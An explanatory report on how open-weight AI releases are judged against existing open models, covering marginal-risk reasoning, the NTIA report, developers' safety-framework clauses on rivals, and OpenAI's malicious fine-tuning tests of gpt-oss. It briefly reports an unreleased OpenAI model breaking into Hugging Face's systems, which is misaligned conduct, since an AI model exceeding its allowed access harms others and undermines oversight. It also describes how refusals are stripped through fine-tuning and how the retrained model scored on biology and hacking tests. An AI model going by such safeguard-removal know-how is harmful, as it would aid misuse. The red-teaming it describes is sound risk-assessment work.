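# Existing open-weight models as the baseline for releasing new AI models

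## What does it mean to judge a release against existing open models?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several developers of such models have defended a release partly by comparing it with models already available. In its simplest form, the argument is that releasing the new model changes little because people can already download one about as capable of helping with serious harm. OpenAI argued partly in this way for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Meta has made related comparisons for its Llama and Muse models. The existing models are then the baseline for judging how much risk a new model adds.

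Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. An existing open-weight model gives a would-be attacker about as much help as the new model would.
2. The attacker can get the existing model as easily as the new one, and will go on being able to.
3. What matters in deciding on a release is the harm it adds, whatever the total harm people could do with the model.

Developers can test whether two models give about the same help, and much of the dispute over particular releases is about how well they ran those tests. But someone can accept every test result and still reject the premise about added harm. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* does so on the ground that the idea excuses unacceptable risk-taking.

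### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can publish them, or it can keep them on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include more than the weights, such as training code and data.

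Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose release in March 2023 showed how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have the weights. Developers of open models do not dispute this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which accompanied the company's own open-weight models, calls release irreversible.

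Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Most attackers don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards (the measures that limit misuse) and post the resulting model for others to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the content filters that a company runs alongside its model as trivial to disable once the weights are released.

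After releasing a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it. Someone running the model on their own machine sends no data back, so the developer has no logs to check for abuse and no account to close.

The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp than this suggests. Users find prompts that bypass closed models' refusals, and some have removed the refusals through fine-tuning services that the developers sell. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

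A mistaken open release can't be reversed, which is a reason for caution. But existing open models can't be withdrawn either, so an attacker whom the new developer turns away can use one of those instead. A rival's closed model makes a much weaker case for release, because its owner can still ban the attacker, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. An open release that catches up with the closed models ends that time, even though it is no better at hacking than they are.

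### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the terms of testing

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Let R(B) be the expected harm in some baseline world B, and R(B + M) the expected harm in the same world once model M is out. Then:

marginal risk of M = R(B + M) − R(B)

Suppose an attacker uses M to cause harm that an older model would have enabled just as well. That harm counts toward M's absolute risk, but it adds nothing to M's marginal risk if B includes the older model. M's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on what B includes.

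One reason to prefer the marginal question is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and that there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Nobody can therefore put a trustworthy number on a model's absolute risk. It is still difficult, but easier, to judge whether one model helps more than another.

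In practice, developers measure capability and infer risk from it, rather than measuring either quantity. They use a few terms for this that recur in every case below.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Crossing one does not settle whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a further judgement about whether the safeguards make a given deployment acceptable. Developers have to pick a baseline mostly when making that judgement.

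Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have something less, often the internet without AI. The result depends on this baseline, so a comparison with web search does not show how much the model adds beyond existing open models.

Elicitation is the training, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Open-weight models need a lot of it. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should assess such a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, since its behaviour on the day of release is only a starting point. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with gpt-oss. Testers will overstate what a release adds if they put more effort into eliciting the new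 model than the old one, and understate it if they do the opposite.

### One model against six baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the judgment of a release. A developer tests a new model, N, on 100 questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures, a skill that someone trying to make a pathogen would need. N answers 55 correctly. The developer also has scores for six possible baselines.

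| Baseline | Score | N compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 20 | +35 |
| Best AI model of 2023 | 30 | +25 |
| The developer's own last model | 45 | +10 |
| Existing open-weight model | 54 | +1 |
| Human experts | 60 | −5 |
| A rival's closed model | 65 | −10 |

N looks alarming compared with a novice using a search engine, but it gets only one more question right than the open-weight model anyone can already download, and on a test of this size that difference is noise. If the developer had set its capability threshold at 50, both N and the existing open-weight model would exceed it. A developer who follows the threshold would stop to add safeguards, while one who uses the existing model as the baseline would release N and could truthfully say that attackers gain almost nothing on this test.

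None of these comparisons is wrong, but they are useful for different questions. The comparison with experts helps show whether the model could replace a scarce skill, though N's shortfall there is little reassurance if the attacker has no expert to ask. Comparing N with the developer's own last model is a convenient way to measure progress, but it does not show whether that last model was safe to release. A comparison with the rival's closed model is incomplete without a look at its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues argue, against both camps, that one should examine how well a closed model's protections work rather than assume it is safe because it is closed.

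The scores in the row that matters most to the argument are averages over many questions, but an attack may fail at one particular step. If the one extra question that N gets right concerns the step where novices usually fail, a one-point difference could matter a good deal. Tse and colleagues call abilities at such steps bottleneck capabilities and advise assessors to examine them specifically. Equal totals are therefore fairly weak evidence of equal help unless the test covers the hard steps.

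### The 2024 framework for marginal risk

The idea of judging open models by marginal risk owes its currency largely to Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. They thought that people on the two sides of the dispute about open models were talking past each other because each had analysed a different part of the problem. Borrowing from threat modelling in computer security, they proposed that any analysis of a given misuse should work through six steps:

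1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist without them.
4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the framework on two cases, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically. Attackers had long had such tools, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the holes first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had existed for decades, but a fine-tuned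 open model let people with no skill produce images of a specific person, and some of the models ran on a phone. The judgment about security holes dates from February 2024 and is less reliable now. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that marginal risk would shift as models and defences changed.

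Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. In the biological case, Gopal and colleagues had reported in 2023 that an open model could supply accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. But much the same information was on the internet, and without a comparison one cannot tell what the model added. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study might still be sound, but that it did not show on its own whether open models had increased the risk. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

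The baseline in the framework's second and third steps is a world without open models, but with web search, existing software and closed AI. Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so a new open model can be compared with an older one, though this differs from the comparison they made. They said that the framework could not by itself settle whether to release a model, since it offers no way to weigh benefits against marginal risks and leaves out unforeseen dangers.

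### The NTIA report

Existing open models became an explicit part of the baseline in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. NTIA wrote it under an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The report considered whether the government should restrict the release of weights for "dual-use foundation models", which are, roughly, large general-purpose models that people could put to seriously harmful uses as well as good ones.

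NTIA received 332 comments. Commenters generally favoured a marginal analysis, but they did not all use the same baseline. Meta named pre-existing technologies and closed models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, added smaller models whose spread would be harder to control.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to meet the definition. The risk also had to come from future open models "over and above" those whose weights were already widely available. In the invented example, N would fail the last condition because of the open-weight model that scored 54.

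NTIA included the third condition because a government cannot un-release a model. A restriction therefore works best on models that are not yet out, and it achieves little if those models are no more dangerous than the ones already available. NTIA added that this consideration matters most for policies that would restrict weights. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems is not a good reason to release another, so a developer who cites the third condition without this warning leaves out part of NTIA's position.

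NTIA found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, especially how long it takes for capabilities in leading closed models to appear in open ones. It also acknowledged a weakness in the whole approach, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out. Their results describe the baseline well but provide little information about the next release, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may emerge only after someone has released it.

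### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

By 2025, the phrase "marginal risk" covered comparisons that could give opposite answers. Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two main ones in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems. The label is slightly loose, since their example is a world with only the technology of 2023, when people already had chatbots, but the important thing is that the date stays fixed. A post-AI baseline is a world that includes the already available models that do most to enable the risk in question.

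In the table above, N looks dangerous compared with the pre-AI baselines (web search and the best model of 2023) but harmless compared with the post-AI baselines (the existing open-weight model and the rival's closed model). A company could publish either comparison as an assessment of marginal risk without saying anything false.

Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They asked developers to make the baseline clear, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last request reflects their worry that post-AI baselines rise with every release, so each model in a series may look safe while the total risk builds up. A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer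 while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The main releases

The argument over existing open models concerns a fairly small number of releases. Lambert (2026) lists most of them in *Open Language Models*, in a timeline made for a lecture at Harvard.

- July 2024: Llama 3.1, from Meta.
- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
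- April 2025: Llama 4, from Meta.
- April 2025: Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba.
- July 2025: Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- August 2025: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- July 2026: Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI.
- August 2026: GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which let vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights.
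- 2026: Muse Spark Open, from Meta.

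## What do companies' safety frameworks say about rivals' models?

A developer's own rules partly determine what it may do with a comparison between models. Many developers publish these rules as a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer in their frameworks, openly or by implication, to how their models compare with rivals'. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, were not among the thirteen.

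Williams and colleagues write that the six companies' frameworks let them lower their safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. That description is accurate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

The difference affects what the developer of the invented model N has to do. N scored 55, against 54 for the existing open-weight model. If the threshold is 50 regardless of what other companies have released, N crosses it, and the developer has to add safeguards or explain why weaker ones are enough. If the developer counts only what N adds to existing models, N adds one point and doesn't cross the threshold, so no requirement applies and the developer has no exemption to explain.

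A company could also consider a rival's model when deciding whether to release weights. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote makes an equally capable open model a sufficient reason to release them, though Google DeepMind's comes close.

| Company | Date of the text | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as having a dangerous capability |
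| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly the same, depending on what "existing tools" means |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How well the company must protect the weights from theft |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether the company goes ahead when risk across the industry is high |

### Rivals' models in the threshold

Microsoft was the most explicit about open-weight models. Under its February 2025 framework, it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and to what level, partly by asking what the model adds to the tools and information people already have, "including currently available open-weights models". Because this baseline includes existing AI models, and so changes as new ones are released, the same model might count as dangerous one year but not the next. Microsoft also considers other factors at this stage, such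 as possible mitigations and the social conditions that affect whether harm occurs, so the existence of a strong open model does not determine the classification by itself.

Amazon's wording, from the same month, is harder to pin down. It has one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for hacking, and both depend on whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". An open-weight model is an existing tool in the ordinary sense of the words. But Amazon's only example is a search engine, which suggests a world without AI, and Williams and colleagues go no further than saying that the phrase might include other models. Amazon has a pre-AI baseline on one reading and a post-AI baseline on the other. (Meta's test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, also puts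 the comparison inside the threshold.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures biological and chemical capability against the tools available in 2021, so later open models don't change the baseline. A model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited use of those 2021 tools. If DeepSeek published a model that helped novices a great deal, an OpenAI model that helped them equally would still be High.

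The High threshold for hacking has no such date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations, and it is unclear whether a bottleneck still counts as existing once a rival's open model has removed it. OpenAI's general criteria suggest that it does, because they limit the framework to harms that people could not cause with existing tools and without frontier AI, again giving 2021 as an example of a cut-off. The hacking threshold does not repeat this limit.

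Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now also uses a fixed date as a baseline in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns models that can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

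### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no provision about rivals' models. The second version, of 15 April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. It deals with the possibility that another developer will build or release a system with High or Critical capability and not use comparable safeguards. (Critical is the threshold above High, for dangers of a new kind with no ready precedent.) OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the baseline risk for everyone and limit how much good its own safeguards can do. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires, on these conditions:

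1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI reserves that term for events that kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or whose economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
3. It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

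OpenAI added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. Under it, OpenAI may lower its protections towards the rival's level but must keep them above it. The clause is therefore narrower than the argument that a release does no harm if something equally dangerous is already available.

The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's announcement presented it as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. An unreleased system probably would not make OpenAI's safeguards against outside misuse pointless unless someone stole it.

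Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguards in another, less noticed way. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, judges whether the safeguards on a High model are good enough. One of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The adjustment clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because rivals' safeguards are weak, and treat this as an ordinary finding that the safeguards are sufficient, without invoking the clause. That would go against the spirit of the marginal-risk section, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

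In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. It has no provision for adjusting safeguards to match rivals. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough further measures. The document also keeps the tools of 2021 as the baseline for biology. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the adjustment clause in that framework remained in effect.

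OpenAI may change its clause on rivals. By August 2026, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. The plans OpenAI set out covered monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not indicate what would happen to the clause on rivals. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that rating. The April 2025 wording appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

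### Why gpt-oss did not need the clause

OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after publishing the adjustment clause, and it compared gpt-oss with other developers' open models. It was not using the clause, which is about lowering safeguards that the framework requires. The framework requires those safeguards only for models that reach High, and gpt-oss did not reach it.

Releasing a model's weights brings it under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI lists weight release among the changes that can make earlier assessments out of date, and says testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be released. It did this with gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning (MFT), retraining the model as an attacker might. It concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the High threshold in both biology and hacking, so there were no High safeguards to adjust. The comparison with existing open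 models was extra evidence in favour of release.

The two pieces of evidence also have different baselines. OpenAI had to judge whether gpt-oss was below High in biology by comparing it with the tools of 2021, so a rival's model from 2025 was irrelevant. The comparison with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models measured how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download. If that comparison were badly flawed, OpenAI would have lost a supporting argument but would still have followed its framework. A mistake about the High threshold would be much more serious, because OpenAI would have released a High model without the safeguards its framework requires.

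In practice, one judgement may affect the other. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence holistically to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and people who know that similar models are already available may find it easier to decide a close case in favour of release. There is no evidence that this happened with gpt-oss, but a threshold with a fixed baseline does not prevent it.

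If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI describes three kinds: making the model robustly refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and giving access only to trusted people. All three depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which it gives up when it publishes the weights.

The adjustment clause would not have helped much either. OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were more protective than those on the rival's model, and it isn't obvious how they could be when both models are free to download. OpenAI might have pointed to dangerous material it had removed from the training data, if attackers would have found it hard to add the missing knowledge. Otherwise the fourth condition comes close to ruling out an open release of a High model, even if a rival has already released one. OpenAI probably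 had closed models in mind when it wrote the clause, since a company can loosen a filter on a closed model slightly and still have a stricter one than its competitor.

### Google DeepMind and the theft of weights

Google DeepMind changed its position twice in sixteen months. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, did not mention rivals' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a reservation that could have applied to any protection in the document. It replaced this with a more specific reservation in September 2025.

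Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security", according to the September version of its framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues. Security here means protecting the weights from theft. The reasoning is fairly convincing when the other model is open-weight, because a thief gains little from stealing Google's model if an equally capable one can be downloaded. It is less convincing for a rival's closed model that may be badly protected but that nobody has stolen yet. The phrase "publicly available models" seems to cover both, because the public can use a closed model without having its weights.

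The clause does not mention publishing weights because a rival has done so, but its reasoning could also support that. If an equivalent open model makes it pointless to guard the weights, it is unclear what harm publishing them would add. Google DeepMind treats open release as a separate case, in which it may adjust security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. That test is broader and more demanding than a comparison with rivals. Google DeepMind could release a model more capable than anything available if the benefits were large enough, but a rival's release would not be sufficient reason on its own.

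Google DeepMind also kept a more general argument from the earlier version, that some protections are of limited use to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. This explains why a company would want others to adopt the same protections, but not what it will do if they refuse.

### Anthropic's exception and its replacement

Anthropic has revised its position more than any other company. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. Rivals' actions could change this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its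 restrictions only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that the added risk from its own models "would be small". In return it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues surveyed, kept this clause. OpenAI's clause, written six months after Anthropic's, is stricter in one respect, because it includes a promise to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic did not make.

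Anthropic (2026) dropped the clause in February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy. The new version separates measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. This was not a return to its 2023 position. Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

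How much a rival's model can affect Anthropic's commitments now depends on the danger. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and checks on who may bypass them. If this is meant literally, the company could no longer drop these protections because a dangerous open model had appeared, as the 2024 clause would have allowed. For models that could automate AI research, it promises to take a list of measures itself but makes no unilateral guarantee of how safe the result will be.

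Anthropic also has rules for arguing from marginal risk. They apply if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. It must then report how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

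Anthropic defines such an argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". On a strict reading of "unavoidably", existing open-weight models would be a legitimate baseline, but most closed models would not, because their owners can still withdraw them. Anthropic does not state this explicitly.

In an appendix, Anthropic also commits to matching or exceeding its relevant competitors' overall protection if all of them can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. It will delay its own models until it can do so, but this commitment applies only to models capable enough to automate AI research. More generally, it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for this. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell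 whether these conditions hold.

Anthropic has thus made reliance on rivals' models more visible, but it has also left itself freer to use that argument. The earlier policy needed an exception because it firmly promised to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that promise, so it no longer needs the exception. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That seems right for the industry-wide recommendations but somewhat harsh on the rules about disclosure and approval.

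### What the frameworks leave undefined

A company that wants to rely on a rival's model has to know how capable that model is. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would establish this. OpenAI promises rigorous confirmation but does not say who will do it, what tests they will use, or whether anyone outside the company will check. The problem is severe with closed models, because a company may have to rely on what its competitor has chosen to publish. It is more manageable with open-weight models, because anyone can download them. The company can run the same tests on the rival's model and its own, and outsiders can repeat the work.

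Even then, the company must decide how much effort to put into eliciting each model's capabilities, and the frameworks do not require equal effort for both. A company that wants to show its model adds little has more reason to get as much as possible out of the rival's model than out of its own.

The frameworks also let the company decide how large an increase is acceptable. OpenAI says it will not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" increment, but neither gave a number, a unit or a date from which to measure. A company might treat a 5 per cent rise in expected harm as too small to matter. If it measured each rise from the level reached after the previous one, ten such rises would increase expected harm by about 63 per cent in total. If it measured from the original level, the second rise would take the total past 10 per cent, and the company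 would have to stop and justify it.

OpenAI's clause has no provision for reversing an adjustment. If a rival later added safeguards to a closed model, OpenAI would have no stated duty to restore its own. A rival cannot take back an open-weight model, so an adjustment made in response to one could last indefinitely.

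## How dangerous could gpt-oss become after malicious fine-tuning?

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, until it reached High capability in biology or hacking. It also asked whether releasing the model would add much to what existing open models could do in biology.

OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not bring the model to High. The evidence is fairly strong for hacking, since even the retrained model could not complete an attack on a small simulated network without help. It is weaker for biology, where the retrained model outscored human experts on some tests. OpenAI has not published the rule it used to decide that this fell short of High.

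The unmodified model was also below OpenAI's thresholds, but that offers little reassurance because anyone can remove its refusals. According to OpenAI, other recent open-weight releases had mostly estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi wrote that the historical way to deal with these challenges was to ignore them. OpenAI instead used malicious fine-tuning. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Eric Wallace, one of the OpenAI researchers who ran the tests, described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm.

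### The assumed attacker

The result of such a test depends on who is assumed to do the retraining. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker who understands machine learning, can gather specialised data and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

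High capability in biology refers to a model's ability to help novices. An attacker who can retrain the model is not a novice, but could post the retrained version for novices to use. OpenAI was a stronger attacker than most real ones would be. It used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and it notes that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

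The assumed attacker differs less than it seems from one who could train a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. This estimate excludes the earlier experiments and the people with the expertise to train the model, so the assumed attacker probably lacks know-how more than money.

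METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than this. That excludes some well-meaning developers. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, and someone else could then fine-tune the improved model further. OpenAI acknowledges that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also produce dangerous abilities, but its threat model did not include a large effort of this kind.

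### What the retraining changed

To remove gpt-oss's refusals, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI then trained one version further on web browsing and biology questions to make it better at biology, and another on security puzzles to make it better at hacking. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not release the retrained models.

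According to OpenAI, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts. Removing refusals costs much less than the budget OpenAI assumed, so poorer attackers could probably get much of the gain.

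To limit the model's knowledge of biology, OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the original training data and cut several ordinary biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. With refusals removed from both, they did about equally well in biology. OpenAI took this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

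That comparison is also evidence that the cuts gave little protection. OpenAI did not try restoring the hazardous material, so the comparison does not show what would happen if an attacker did. OpenAI lists this as one way someone might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

### The biology tests

OpenAI's model card reports five biology tests. The experts used for comparison were mostly scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. A score at the 80th percentile is at least as high as the scores of four out of five of them.

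| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Choose answers about know-how that people rarely write down | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above 63%, below 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose answers about failed virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
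| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54%; median 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that are not online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below |

The retrained model scored higher than individual experts on three tests and lower on two. It did well at answering multiple-choice questions and writing about established material, but poorly at working out on its own why a procedure had failed. ProtocolQA was originally a multiple-choice test, but OpenAI removed the choices to make it harder and more realistic.

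OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this evaluation. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Models could not have memorised the answers from the internet, which makes it the better of the two troubleshooting tests. But the expert score comes from only twelve people, who each answered one question per procedure, so a single question changes a person's score by almost two percentage points. A model slightly below the expert score would not be clearly worse than the experts.

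Still, OpenAI had reason to give these two tests extra weight, since novices are likely to get stuck when an experiment fails. OpenAI cited the model's weakness at troubleshooting and its inability to process images when explaining why gpt-oss fell short of High in biology. The inability to process images is a weaker reason, because an attacker could have another model describe a photograph.

OpenAI's research paper and model card differ slightly on how the retrained gpt-oss compared with o3, the closed model OpenAI used as its main reference point. In the paper, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. In the model card, o3 was ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. The paper's results are for a version from just before the end of training and the card's are for the released version, and OpenAI warns that the numbers are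 not exactly comparable. Because the one-point lead did not hold across both versions, the Tacit Knowledge result is best treated as a tie.

The two models scored closer together in outside testing. OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with risks from biotechnology, on four further tests, ranging from basic molecular biology to questions that only a few specialists in the world could answer. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. SecureBio also examined the model by hand and gave it longer design tasks, and found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough. OpenAI also tried to raise the biology scores by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this made no difference.

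### The hacking tests

OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability with puzzles and simulated networks. In the puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 of the easier puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card, its score was three points below o3's.

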